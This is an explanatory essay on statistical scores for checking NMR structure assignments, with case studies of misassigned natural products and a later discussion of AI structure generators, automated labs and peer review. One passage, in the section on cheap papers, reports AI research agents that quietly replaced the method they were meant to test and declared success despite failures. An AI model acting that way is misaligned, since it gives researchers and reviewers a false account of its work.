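### How DP4 and DP4+ work

Before these scores existed, chemists mostly compared average errors, as Rychnovsky did for hexacyclinol. An average error can show which candidate fits best, but not how confident the chemist should be in that choice.

DP4 first removes systematic errors. It fits a straight line through a plot of the calculated shifts against the measured ones, then uses the line to rescale the calculated shifts. It converts each remaining error, *e*, into a tail probability, which is the chance that a correct structure would give an error at least that large:

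*p* = 2 × [1 − *T*(|*e*| / σ)]

Here σ is the typical spread of errors for molecules of known structure, and *T* is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal distribution. The degrees of freedom, ν, set how thick the tails are. With σ = 2 ppm and ν = 11, for example, an error of 1 ppm gives *p* = 0.63 and one of 4 ppm gives *p* = 0.07.

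DP4 then multiplies these probabilities over all *N* atoms of a candidate and divides by the sum of the products for all the candidates:

P(candidate *i*) = (*p*<sub>*i*1</sub> × *p*<sub>*i*2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*iN*</sub>) / (sum of the same product over every listed candidate)

The published formula leaves out the factor of 2, which cancels in the division. The calculation applies Bayes's theorem, treating every listed candidate as equally likely at the start.

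Multiplying over many atoms can turn a slight advantage into near certainty. Suppose candidate A is off by 1.0 ppm at each of 30 carbons and candidate B by 1.4 ppm. With the same σ and ν, each carbon favours A by a factor of only about 1.26, but over 30 carbons these factors multiply to about 1,000, so A scores 99.9%. For comparison, *The DP5 probability, quantification and visualisation of structural uncertainty in single molecules* (Howarth and Goodman, 2022) reports an average error of 1.57 ppm for a highly optimised DFT calculation.

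DP4 multiplies the probabilities of the errors at different atoms, which is justified only if those errors are independent. They often aren't, because one wrongly favoured conformation can change the computed shifts of many carbons at once, and DP4 then counts a single mistake as many separate pieces of evidence.

DP4+ also uses the unscaled shifts, because scaling can remove real differences between similar structures. Without scaling, the errors are not centred on zero, and they differ between atoms with double or triple bonds and atoms with only single bonds. DP4+ therefore uses six error distributions, three for carbon and three for hydrogen. The developers estimated these from 72 known molecules, separately for each of 24 combinations of DFT settings.

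Marcarino and colleagues report that the two sets of shifts often compensate for each other's failures, so DP4+ picks the right candidate more often than DP4. But both sets come from the same calculation. If each favours a candidate by 30 to 1, multiplying the odds gives 900 to 1, or 99.9%, which would be justified only if the two sets were independent. The ranking may well improve while the percentage becomes too extreme.

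Chemists can also use DP4+ to distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. They attach a reagent that exists in only one mirror-image form, which turns the two possibilities into diastereomers with different spectra. In a test on 114 systems, DP4+ identified the right form in 96% of cases from a single such experiment.

### When the true structure is not on the list

An invented example shows what happens if the list omits the true structure. In it, a chemist has thought of two candidates for a molecule with ten carbons, and both are wrong. The table uses the same σ and ν as before.

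| Candidate | Error at each carbon | Product of the tail probabilities | Score if the list omits the true structure | Score if the list includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong structure A | 2.4 ppm | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| Wrong structure B | 3.3 ppm | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| True structure | 1.0 ppm | 10⁻² | Not listed | 99.99% |

Structure A fits equally well in the last two columns. Its score drops sharply in the last one only because a better candidate was added. DP4 and DP4+ scores must add up to 100% across the candidates, so these methods cannot reject every candidate, even if all of them fit badly.

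The chance that the top candidate is right is the chance that the list contains the true structure, multiplied by the chance that the score then ranks it first. If the list includes it 90% of the time and the score then ranks it first 95% of the time, the top candidate is right in 85.5% of cases, even if the program reports a probability of 99.9% in every case.

Looking at the errors themselves gives some protection. Marcarino and colleagues advise investigating any scaled error above 10 ppm for carbon or 1 ppm for hydrogen. If every candidate has the same large error, and the atom is not one whose shift DFT predicts poorly, such as a carbon bonded to bromine, the constitution may be wrong. But nothing in the invented example would trigger this warning.

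### How chemists have used DP4+

Marcarino, Sarotti and colleagues examined every paper that had cited DP4+ up to December 2020. Chemists had used DP4+ to help determine more than 200 structures, and in about 90% of cases they were trying to work out the relative configuration.

About 70% of the structures assigned by computation had further support, such as a crystal structure, a total synthesis or more specialised spectroscopy, which leaves roughly 60 without it. The 70% figure is encouraging, but it isn't a success rate, because the support varied in strength and the figure doesn't measure how often a strong test contradicted the calculation.

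Chemists compared only two candidates in 70% of the calculations and four in another 25%. The largest comparison covered 128 stereoisomers of one compound. Marcarino and colleagues defend short lists when other data have excluded the other candidates, because a longer list takes more computing time and includes more wrong structures that could fit by chance. That is reasonable, but any mistake in the reasoning that shortened the list also affects the score.

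About 30% of the papers used the DFT settings that the developers recommend. Another 34% used one of the other 23 combinations for which DP4+ had error distributions, and 36% used settings for which it had none. Marcarino and colleagues say that using settings without their own distributions is not a mistake by itself but can make the result less accurate. Some of these papers reduced the risk by using only the scaled shifts, which are less sensitive to the choice of distribution. But only 13% of all the papers did this, so at least 23% combined unscaled shifts with distributions estimated for different settings.

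The review also found mistakes in using the spreadsheet that calculates the score:

- The user selects settings from a menu that differ from those used in the calculation. In one example, selecting the wrong basis set (the mathematical functions that describe the electrons) reversed the order of the two candidates.
- The user marks an atom as having the wrong kind of bonds, so the spreadsheet applies the wrong distribution.
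- The atom numbers change between conformations, so the average mixes shifts from different parts of the molecule. Some papers had carbon errors above 20 ppm that probably arose this way.
- The search misses important conformations, or the average counts the same one twice.

Some papers reported stereoisomers whose computed shifts differed by more than 40 ppm at the same carbon, which a change in configuration could hardly explain. Marcarino and colleagues say that only a few papers contained such errors, but chose not to name the papers in that discussion. This spared the chemists involved from speculation about their results, but readers cannot tell which assignments need rechecking. A referee who receives only the final percentage cannot find these mistakes either.

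### Cryptoconcatone H and littordial F

The score can also give a high probability to the wrong structure when experts use it properly. In *Catalytic Asymmetric Synthesis and Stereochemical Revision of (+)-Cryptoconcatone H*, Della Felice, Sarotti and Pilli (2017) computed the spectra of all eight possible diastereomers of this plant compound to decide which one to synthesize. DP4+ rejected the published structure and gave a probability of 99.9% to one alternative and 0.1% to another.

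They synthesized both alternatives, and the natural product turned out to be the structure with a probability of 0.1%. Its average error was 1.3 ppm for carbon and 0.10 ppm for hydrogen, compared with 1.0 and 0.08 ppm for the wrong structure. Most of the difference came from parts of the molecule that were the same in both candidates. Limiting the comparison to the ring where they differed weakened the preference for the wrong structure. A later study found no sign that the calculation had described the molecule's shapes badly, so the wrong structure seems to have fitted slightly better by chance.

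Publishing on the basis of the 99.9% probability alone would have been a mistake, but the calculation was still useful. It correctly ruled out the published structure and reduced eight possible targets to two, which saved a good deal of laboratory work.

For littordial F, the list of candidates omitted the true structure. Chemists isolated the compound from strawberry guava leaves in 2019 and proposed a structure with an eight-membered ring. They were uncertain about one stereocentre, so they used DP4+ with only the carbon shifts to choose between its two possible configurations. Both candidates contained the eight-membered ring, which was wrong.

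The correction came from considering how the plant makes the compound. In *Biomimetic synthesis enables the structure revision of littordials E and F* (2020), Vieira de Castro, Yahiaoui and colleagues argued that a common type of reaction between two known building blocks would give a six-membered ring instead. They then made the revised structure from three simple components, and although the yield was low, the product supported their proposal. George, whose group did this work, calls the original ring "implausible". A chemist who knew this family of compounds could therefore have doubted the original structure without any calculation, whereas a better version of DP4+ would still have selected one of two wrong structures.

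### Hydrogen bonds in the hyacinthacines

The hyacinthacines are a family of small plant compounds with several OH groups. Sarotti's group tested DP4+ on 40 of them with known structures. With the recommended settings, DP4+ gave the wrong stereoisomer the highest probability for 11 of them.

The cause was hydrogen bonds within the molecule. An OH group can bond weakly to another oxygen or nitrogen, which pulls the molecule into a folded shape. In water or methanol, the solvent competes for these bonds and the molecule opens up. The standard calculation treats the solvent as a uniform medium without individual molecules, so it can greatly overestimate how often the folded shapes occur.

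The chemist can't simply distrust every calculation that predicts such bonds, because most of the 29 correct assignments also had them in their leading conformations. Marcarino and colleagues describe several remedies:

- Remove the conformations with suspicious hydrogen bonds and calculate the score again. On the simplest members of the family, this improved the results where the standard method had failed and did not disturb the five correct ones.
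- Use a solvent model that includes an extra term for the layer of solvent next to the molecule.
- Ignore the computed energies altogether. The program repeatedly removes some conformations, gives the rest random energies and recalculates the score, and the chemist looks at which candidate the results favour overall.

The third method identified all 40 compounds correctly, and random energies worked surprisingly better than computed ones. However, the developers designed the method for the same family of compounds they tested it on, and they already knew the right answers. It needs to be tested on other flexible molecules before chemists rely on it as much as the perfect result suggests.

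Marcarino and colleagues warn against adjusting the share of each conformation until the predicted shifts match the measured ones, because this can help a wrong candidate as much as the right one. They recommend checking the highest-scoring candidate against coupling constants and NOE distances instead. These measurements depend on the molecule's shape differently from how shifts do, so they can reveal that the calculation has favoured the wrong conformations.

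### Errors that computed shifts exposed

Chemists have also used computed shifts to find many wrong structures, including 16 of the 119 in Kutateladze and Reddy's survey. In many of these cases the evidence was the size of the differences between computed and measured shifts, not a probability score. A chemist can use these differences to reject a structure without having a better one.

The structure published in 1989 for aquatolide, a compound from a plant in the daisy family, contained a ladder of fused four-membered rings, which is extremely rare in nature. Lodewyk, Soldi and colleagues (2012), in *The Correct Structure of Aquatolide*, computed the NMR spectrum of that structure and found that it did not match the measured one. They then found a structure with a different skeleton whose computed spectrum did match, isolated the compound again, and confirmed the new structure by further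 NMR measurements and crystallography.

Dean Tantillo, one of the chemists, says in Chemistry World's *NMR predictions solve the structure of a chemical isolated from a member* that they computed "a couple of hundred other possibilities" that were also clearly wrong. Elyashberg (2013), in *Aquatolide Structure Elucidation*, reports 60 alternatives. Either way, replacing the published structure took dozens or hundreds of sets of calculations, while checking it took one.

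Elyashberg then entered the data into ACD/Labs' structure generator, which produced three structures in 0.05 seconds. The correct structure ranked first, and the published one was not among them. The published structure would have required three HMBC signals to cross four bonds. DFT calculations on the three candidates would then have been enough. Elyashberg concludes that the program could have prevented the original error, but the HMBC data came from the 2012 paper, and the chemists in 1989 may not have had data good enough for the same result.

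Aquatolide was a favourable case because the wrong structure fitted so badly. Goodman told Chemistry World that the calculated spectrum often "looks different, but not that different". Such a result can justify another experiment but doesn't settle whether the structure is right.

The original chemists inferred part of the configuration of glabramycin B, an antibiotic made by a soil fungus, from a large coupling constant of 9.6 Hz. A related compound, dictyosphaeric acid, had the opposite arrangement at one of the stereocentres involved. Li (2015), in *Structural revision of glabramycins B and C, antibiotics from the fungus Neosartorya glabra*, computed the carbon shifts and key coupling constants for all the candidate stereoisomers. Both favoured a different configuration from the published one, and a total synthesis of glabramycin B later confirmed the revision. Chhetri and colleagues note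 that earlier work on dictyosphaeric acid had explained how the arrangement Li proposed could produce such a large coupling, so a literature search might have prevented the error.

Sometimes the first several replacement structures fail too. For the published structure of one of the decurrensides, compounds from a Chinese herb, the computed shift of one carbon differed from the measured shift by more than 10 ppm. The predicted coupling constant between two hydrogens was 0.2 Hz, but the measured value was 5 Hz. Chemists computed several alternatives, none of which fitted, before they found one that matched both the shifts and the couplings. DP4 would have divided 100% probability among those first alternatives, and a chemist who trusted the percentages might have stopped there.

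### Triterpenoids with the same published shifts

A search for a rival structure can start from existing data. Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues found their nine misassigned triterpenoids by searching NAPROC-13, a database of carbon shifts for more than 26,000 natural products. The nine fell into several small groups with the same shifts within each group, such as three structures with one set of shifts and two with another.

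Within a group, the search alone shows that something is probably wrong, because such different structures should not give the same spectrum. It does not show which structure is right, so Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues computed the shifts by DFT.

| Plant that gave the misassigned compound | Error of the published structure: typical (largest), in ppm | Error of the replacement: typical (largest), in ppm |
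|---|---|---|
| *Lantana camara* | 5.1 (15.0) | 0.8 (2.1) |
| *Licania tomentosa* | 4.1 (12.1) | 0.8 (2.1) |
| *Tripterygium doianum* | 5.6 (17.9) | 1.4 (3.8) |
| *Dracocephalum forrestii* | 3.1 (13.2) | 1.1 (3.1) |
| *Diospyros angustifolia* | 1.8 (5.1) | 1.3 (4.3) |

The first two compounds turned out to be the same substance, although chemists had drawn them with different carbon skeletons. Chemists had published the correct structure of the third in 1983, 19 years before the wrong one appeared. Checking the shifts against earlier literature would have exposed the conflict.

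The errors alone make the first four results convincing. In the last row, the two candidates differ at one stereocentre and their errors are much closer to each other, yet DP4 gave the replacement a probability of 100%. The conclusion is probably right, but crystallography of a simple derivative is better evidence for it, and had already established the replacement's structure.

The database did not always contain the right structure. The structures assigned to two compounds with the same shifts were both wrong, and the best fit was a stereoisomer that nobody had reported as a natural product. Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues found it by computing other configurations around two suspect stereocentres. They also revised one compound by analogy with a relative they had just corrected, which is sensible, but the same kind of inference has spread errors through other families of compounds.

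In several cases they improved the fit by swapping the signals of some carbons, assuming that the original papers had matched them to the wrong atoms. Such mistakes are common, but each swap also adds a way for a candidate structure to fit, even if it is wrong. This matters less when the wrong structure is off by 15 ppm than when the two candidates are nearly tied.

The database search takes minutes, but it can only find compounds that someone has already reported. More than 6% of NAPROC-13's entries correct structural errors in papers, so there are many errors that even a quick search could find.

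### Scores for a single structure

Howarth and Goodman designed a newer score, DP5, to judge one structure without comparing it with alternatives. DP4 uses the same error distribution for every carbon, although DFT is more accurate for some surroundings than for others. DP5 uses a database of 63,542 prediction errors from 5,140 known molecules. For each carbon in a proposed structure, it calculates how unusual the observed error is, giving most weight to database errors for carbons in similar surroundings. It then combines the results for the whole molecule in a way that stops any one carbon from dominating the score.

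To turn this result into a probability, Howarth and Goodman needed examples of wrong structures. They paired real spectra with other molecules that had the same number of carbons, then weighted these wrong pairs so that their average errors resembled those of the correct pairs. DP5 compares a new structure's result with the results for the correct and wrong pairs.

DP5 can give a probability of at most about 72%. Howarth and Goodman explain that carbon shifts alone cannot justify more confidence because DFT is not accurate enough, and a wrong structure can fit as well as the right one. The score has no comparable lower limit and can fall close to zero.

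The maximum score, 72%, is fairly weak evidence. If the calculation treats right and wrong structures as equally common, as they roughly were in the weighted test set, a score of 72% is 2.6 times as likely for a right structure as for a wrong one. If 7% of published structures are wrong, that score would raise a reader's confidence in a particular structure from 93% to about 97%. A score near zero would change the reader's confidence far more.

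Howarth and Goodman tried DP5 on 13 published structures that chemists had since revised. It gave 12 of the wrong structures a probability at or near zero. For the 13th, it gave the wrong structure a higher probability than the right one, probably because the right structure contains several bromine atoms.

DP5 also gave low probabilities to three of the corrected structures. In one of these cases, the original chemists had missed a signal in the spectrum. DP4 gave 100% to the wrong structure, while DP5 gave both structures low probabilities, which was more useful because the data were faulty. After Howarth and Goodman included the missing signal, the probability of the correct structure rose to 21.6% and that of the wrong one stayed at zero. Even so, three false alarms out of 13 correct structures is a high rate. Experts had already misassigned these molecules, so the rate for ordinary ones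 is probably lower.

DP5 is no better than DP4 at choosing between stereoisomers. On 42 difficult problems where the candidates included the true structure, DP4 picked it 19 times and DP5 16 times, using only carbon shifts. Both did better than chance but were wrong more than half the time. The spectra of diastereomers typically differ by an average of 1 to 2 ppm, which is about the size of the calculation error.

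The latest version, DP5q, removes the DFT calculation. Kotlyarov, Howarth and Goodman (2026), in *DP5 without DFT*, trained a neural network on 22,349 records to predict a range of plausible shifts for each carbon, with a probability for each part of the range. A proposed structure scores well if the measured shifts fall near the middle of the ranges predicted for it. The network does in seconds what previously took months of processor time.

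On 24 published structures and their revisions, DP5q scored the revision higher in 22 cases when it considered one conformation per molecule, and in all 24 after a quick search for other conformations. This is an excellent result, though comparing average errors alone got 23 right. The test gave the program both structures, whereas a journal checking a new paper would have only the proposed one. The journal would need to know how often a fixed threshold rejects wrong structures and how often it rejects correct ones.

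Kotlyarov and colleagues recommend rejecting structures that score below 0.2. In a larger test of 5,000 correct and 5,614 incorrect pairings of structure and spectrum, most of the incorrect pairings scored near zero. But each incorrect structure was another molecule from the dataset that happened to have the same formula. A structure that a chemist has proposed to fit the spectrum is likely to be much harder to reject.

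DP5q found the right answer in 12 of the 42 stereochemistry problems with a single conformation, 18 with conformations from DFT, and 25 with a faster search that takes a few minutes. The 25 is the best result among the scores tested, but it probably overstates DP5q's accuracy a little because it is the best of three methods tried on the same problems. DP5q still chose the wrong structure in the other 17, even though the true one was among the candidates.

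## Checking results that AI systems produce

DP5q scores a structure that a chemist has already proposed. Other neural networks now generate the structure directly from the spectra. This makes structures easier to produce, but they still need checking.

### From a spectrum straight to a structure

Many of these networks work a little like translation software. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string (ethanol is CCO). The network takes in a spectrum and writes a string one symbol at a time, using probabilities it learned from known molecules. Running it again on the same spectrum can give a different string, so a user can collect a list of candidates.

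Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation*, used simulated hydrogen and carbon spectra of about two million molecules, most for training and the rest for testing. Their network does not receive the molecular formula, so it must also infer which elements are present. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Diffusion Models for Small Molecule Structure Elucidation from NMR Spectra*, gave their model, ChefNMR, the formula. It starts with the right atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into a molecule. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NMRTrans*, trained a network on real spectra extracted from journal papers.

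| Model | Test spectra | Formula given | Right on the first guess | Right within the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Simulated, up to 40 atoms besides hydrogen | No | 38.9% | 57.9% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Simulated, natural products | Yes | 40% | Over 65% |
| Yang and colleagues | Real, from journals | No | 31.7% | 48.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Real, from journals | Yes | 42.8% | 61.2% |

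The models can't be ranked from the table because their test sets differ. But the results are impressive for one-dimensional spectra alone, without the COSY and HMBC data that chemists normally rely on. Accuracy falls as molecules get larger. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the right structure was among the first 15 guesses about 73% of the time for molecules with 20 non-hydrogen atoms and about 15% of the time for those with 40 (betulinic acid has 33).

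The models of Hu and Xiong and their colleagues also ignore configuration, which accounted for 61% of the marine errors that Shen and colleagues collected. Unlike CASE programs, which try to list every structure consistent with the data, these models sample structures that seem probable given their training, so a confident first guess is not evidence that no other structure fits the data.

A chemist who has just run a reaction knows the starting materials as well as the product's spectrum. Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their network the precursors, the molecules from which a chemist could make the unknown one, in *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation*. With precursors one reaction away, the accuracy of the network's first guess on simulated spectra rose from 38.9% to 85.4%. Unrelated precursors reduced accuracy only slightly.

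More similar precursors generally helped more, up to a point. The right structure was among the first 15 guesses up to 95.8% of the time with fairly similar precursors, but about 91% of the time with nearly identical ones, which the network sometimes copied. The spectra mostly prevented this. The network copied the precursor in 4.8% of its guesses for such cases, compared with 31% for a version that saw the precursors but no spectra. Macahydantoin B's discoverers made a similar mistake when they relied too heavily on a related compound.

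### Simulated and real spectra

Real spectra contain noise, impurities and solvent signals that simulations mostly leave out. The 2025 network of Hu and colleagues identified none of the real test compounds until they trained it further on 50 real examples. Its top 15 guesses then included the right structure 21.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% on simulated spectra. ChefNMR's first guess was right for 56% of 238 simple molecules from a teaching collection, and for 21% of a larger, more varied set with only carbon spectra.

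Training on real spectra avoids much of this drop, but it creates a different problem. Yang and colleagues treated the structures that chemists published with the spectra as the correct answers. If a published structure is wrong, a network is marked right for repeating the error and wrong for finding the correct structure. Most compounds in chemistry journals probably come from known starting materials, so errors should be rarer than among natural products. Even so, such a test measures agreement with chemists, and it becomes less informative as the models approach the accuracy of the literature.

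### General language models on the same task

A general language model can also attempt the task without any training on spectra. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around such a model. The agent had the formula, raw one-dimensional spectra from real measurements, tables of typical chemical shifts and tools for processing the data. For comparison, two general coding agents worked from the same spectra. They could write their own programs but had no chemistry tools.

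| Test set | Agent with chemistry tools (Kimi K2.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 molecules for teaching | 80.9% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| 15 small molecules | 71.1% | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| 34 drug-like molecules | 20.6% | 12.7% | 6.9% |

The figures are for the first guess. On the 15 small molecules, graduate students scored 66.7%, so the agent's lead is less than one molecule. With five guesses each, the students did better than the agent, at 84% against 78%. A specialised network trained partly on real spectra reached 96% on a subset of the teaching molecules, well above the agent. Newer general models released since these tests would probably do better.

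Before giving an answer, the agent tests it against the data in four ways:

- The formula must match exactly.
- The number of rings and multiple bonds must agree with the formula.
- The areas under the hydrogen signals must account for roughly the right number of hydrogens.
- The number of distinct types of hydrogen and carbon must be compatible with the spectra.

Espejo Morales and colleagues stress that passing these tests shows only that a structure fits the data. The tests are also fairly weak. For example, 2-chlorotoluene and 3-chlorotoluene differ in where a chlorine atom is attached to the ring. But they have the same formula, the same number of rings and double bonds, and the same number of hydrogen and carbon types, so all four tests would give the same result for both. Choosing between them depends on how the language model interprets the shifts and splitting.

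The agent's failures resemble those of human chemists. It sometimes settled too early on one family of molecules and did not reconsider, especially when the spectra contained impurities or overlapping signals. While working on a compound with three bromine atoms, it tried several alternatives and then wrote in its reasoning that it was "running out of ideas". This accurately described an incomplete search, but a final answer would not normally include it.

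### Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

If a model could flag its own mistakes, people would only need to check the doubtful answers. Hu and colleagues tested part of this ability by having their 2025 network rank its 15 candidate structures by the probabilities it had assigned them. When the right structure was on the list, the network ranked it first 80% of the time. The ranking is useful, but like a DP4 score, it cannot show that all the candidates are wrong.

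In a second ranking method, the network separately predicted which fragments the molecule contained, and candidates with those fragments were favoured. The top candidate was right for 42.2% of molecules when there were five candidates, but for 37.9% when there were 30, although the longer lists contained the right structure more often. The longer lists also contained more wrong structures that happened to have the predicted fragments. An imperfect check can therefore become less reliable as the number of candidate answers grows.

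Xiong and colleagues left a measure of confidence for ChefNMR to future work, as did Espejo Morales and colleagues for their agent. The most thorough tests of confidence come from mass spectrometry, which can break a molecule up and weigh the pieces. This takes very little material but reveals much less about the structure than NMR. *Unlocking High-Fidelity Molecular Generation from Mass Spectra via Dual-Stream Line Graph Diffusion* (2026) reports that an earlier model, MADGEN, was right on its first guess 2.1% of the time. Allowing ten guesses raised this only to 2.4%.

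In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied an easier version of the task, in which networks chose from up to 256 candidate structures that always included the right one. The first choice was right for 13.1% of spectra with a simple type of network and 17.4% with a more advanced one.

They then compared ways of deciding which answers to trust, on a scale where 0 means rejecting all the wrong answers first and 1 means rejecting answers at random. The probability that the simple network gave to its top candidate scored 0.37. Combining five separately trained networks and measuring their uncertainty over the whole list of candidates did slightly better, at 0.35. Measuring how far a spectrum was from the training data scored about 0.98, hardly better than chance. This is disappointing because a warning would be most useful for unfamiliar compounds.

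Even with a perfect measure of confidence, a laboratory can accept few of a weak model's answers. If 131 of 1,000 first choices are right and the laboratory tolerates errors in 10% of the answers it accepts, it can accept at most about 145. It has to reject the other 855 or pass them to an expert.

Jürgens and colleagues also describe a procedure that sets the confidence threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit with high probability. The guarantee holds only if new spectra resemble those used to set the threshold. A chemist studying an unusual organism cannot assume that they do, or that the right structure is on the list.

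### The A-Lab dispute

An automated laboratory can also make the compound, which seems to be a stronger check. In 2023 A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds. The targets came from computer predictions, software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Software then identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

A powder contains many tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so the diffraction spots that a single crystal would give merge into a row of peaks. To identify the contents, software calculates the peaks expected from candidate compounds and adjusts the calculation until it fits the measured pattern. As with NMR shifts, more than one structure may fit.

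A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London re-examined the results and published their criticism in 2024. They concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They judged the automated fitting unreliable. They also objected that the predicted compounds gave each element its own positions in the crystal, when similar elements in real materials often share positions at random. The critics argued that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

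Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that it aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and acknowledged that a person could fit the X-ray data better. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, still credits A-Lab with synthesizing dozens of inorganic compounds, but does not call them new. It adds that the later scrutiny showed how much "success" depends on identifying compounds reliably.

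The critics' argument about disorder matters more for automated science in general. If they are right, the predictions and the identification shared the assumption that every element had its own place in the structure. Better software for fitting the data would not have helped much unless someone had added disordered materials to the candidates. The robots provided physical evidence, but the conclusion depended on which explanations the software tested.

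### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks whether each step follows from the rules. Finding a proof may take years, but checking it this way requires no insight and does not rely on the opinion of any person or AI model.

A formal proof can even establish that an answer is unique. To prove that an equation has exactly one solution, a mathematician has to rule out every other candidate, including those nobody has thought of. Chemists cannot rule out every alternative to a proposed structure in this way, because their rules, such as the usual range of an HMBC signal, have exceptions.

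In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an AI model. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Mathematicians have to read the other 400 or so themselves, or translate them into a formal language so that a computer can check them.

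A proof checker rejects a step that changes a plus sign to a minus sign without justification. But if the theorem itself is stated with the wrong sign and the proof establishes it as stated, the checker will accept the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Checking that a Lean statement means the same thing as the sentence in the paper can be harder than it sounds. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the answer has to be a natural number too. Dividing by zero also gives 0 by convention. A statement that overlooks such conventions may be true in Lean but mean something different from the sentence in the paper. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict one another, so nothing satisfies them. The reader has to check every new definition for similar problems.

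Even so, reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking a long proof. The remaining errors are also easier to look for, because they can only be in the part that people have to read.

Some other fields have partial versions of this check. Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them. This works well when the score measures what the researchers want, but most research has no such score.

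### Cheap papers and expensive reviews

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one AI system that writes whole research papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 in 228 hours. Leike estimates that reviewing a paper takes 12 hours, so reviewing those 100 would take 1,200 hours, more than five times as long as the system took to write them.

A well-written paper may also misdescribe what the AI system did. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine learning studies from idea to manuscript, and three failed. In one, training ran into time limits, so the agent replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler standard one. Even if the new code ran correctly, it would not test the original idea. The agents also tended to declare success despite obvious failures.

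The models in that study date from 2025, and current ones are more capable. But reviewers' verdicts on the fourth study also varied. Three AI reviewers and one person assessed the resulting paper before a conference accepted it. One AI reviewer gave it the highest score of the four and found no significant weaknesses, while the other two and the person considered its scope limited.

Reviewers could catch more of these problems if they could inspect the work behind a paper. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but found the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a particular result for only 38%. With the code alone, a reviewer may be able to rerun the system but not tell whether the paper reports the best of many attempts.

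Scientists who use AI as an assistant also spend time checking its output. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Achim (2026) notes in *The Verification Bottleneck* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saving on checking AI outputs. Someone who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of that on checking would use an hour and three-quarters and keep most of the benefit. However, the survey measures how long scientists spend on checking, which may be too little to catch the errors.

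### A model of peer review

Achim's own contribution is an economic model of what happens to peer review when research becomes cheaper to produce. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious it appears. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more scientific knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ambitious work is costly to produce, especially for weaker researchers, so its scope helps the editor to identify strong work.
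2. AI makes ambitious-looking work cheaper, and weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily.
3. The editor can demand still more scope to tell them apart, but reviewers then need more time for each paper.
4. Eventually the editor has to treat strong and weak work more alike, and more of the reviewers' time goes to weak papers.
5. Reviewers get less out of reviewing and offer less time.

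Beyond some point, making papers easier to produce therefore stops increasing the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This result depends on the editor being unable to see how good each paper is. If the editor could, the same change would never reduce verified knowledge in the model and could increase it.

This is a mathematical result about a simplified journal, so it shows that a decline is possible, not that one is happening. Some of the evidence Achim cites suggests that one is. The publisher Elsevier received about 20% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. At one large submission system, the share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. The last two figures imply that the number of reviews people agreed to write stayed about the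 same or rose slightly, though editors had to send more invitations to get them.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, makes a similar argument without the mathematics. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged many people from submitting worthless ones. Journals relied on this filter, though nobody designed it. Structure determination lost a similar filter when NMR replaced degradation.

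### Whether better AI checkers will close the gap

AI may also reduce the work of checking results. Achim's model supports this view, because better checking technology shortens each review and encourages reviewers to do more reviewing. Chemistry already has such technology, including DP5q and Robien's CSEARCH.

Ma doubts that better AI will be enough, for two main reasons. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems even if the best ones become trustworthy. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, while someone has to run a better checker on each one.

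Neither reason seems decisive. A journal can use the best available checker whatever system the author used. Applying it to every paper is affordable if each check costs a few dollars, and computers can check many papers at once. Ma's stronger point is that AI checkers have so far missed many significant errors in manuscripts, but that could change quickly, because the tests Ma cites used earlier models.

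A more lasting obstacle is that some papers do not contain the information needed to judge them, for example when two structures fit the published spectra equally well. Deciding between the structures takes a new measurement or a synthesis, and better reading does not make either much easier. An AI checker could still save a lot of work by identifying the rival structure and an experiment that would distinguish the two.

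### Structured research records

To make checking easier, Ma proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper. This is a diagram that shows claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as separate items, with links for which items support, expand or contradict others. A paper presents this network as continuous prose, so each reader has to reconstruct it. Drawing the blueprint is extra work that the author does once, and it saves every later reader some effort.

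The idea comes from mathematics, where teams use such diagrams to divide a long proof into small pieces before writing it in Lean. Outside mathematics, no program can certify the links, so a blueprint only makes an argument easier to inspect. Ma has built a prototype, but the proposal still needs evidence that reviewers with a blueprint catch more errors or work faster.

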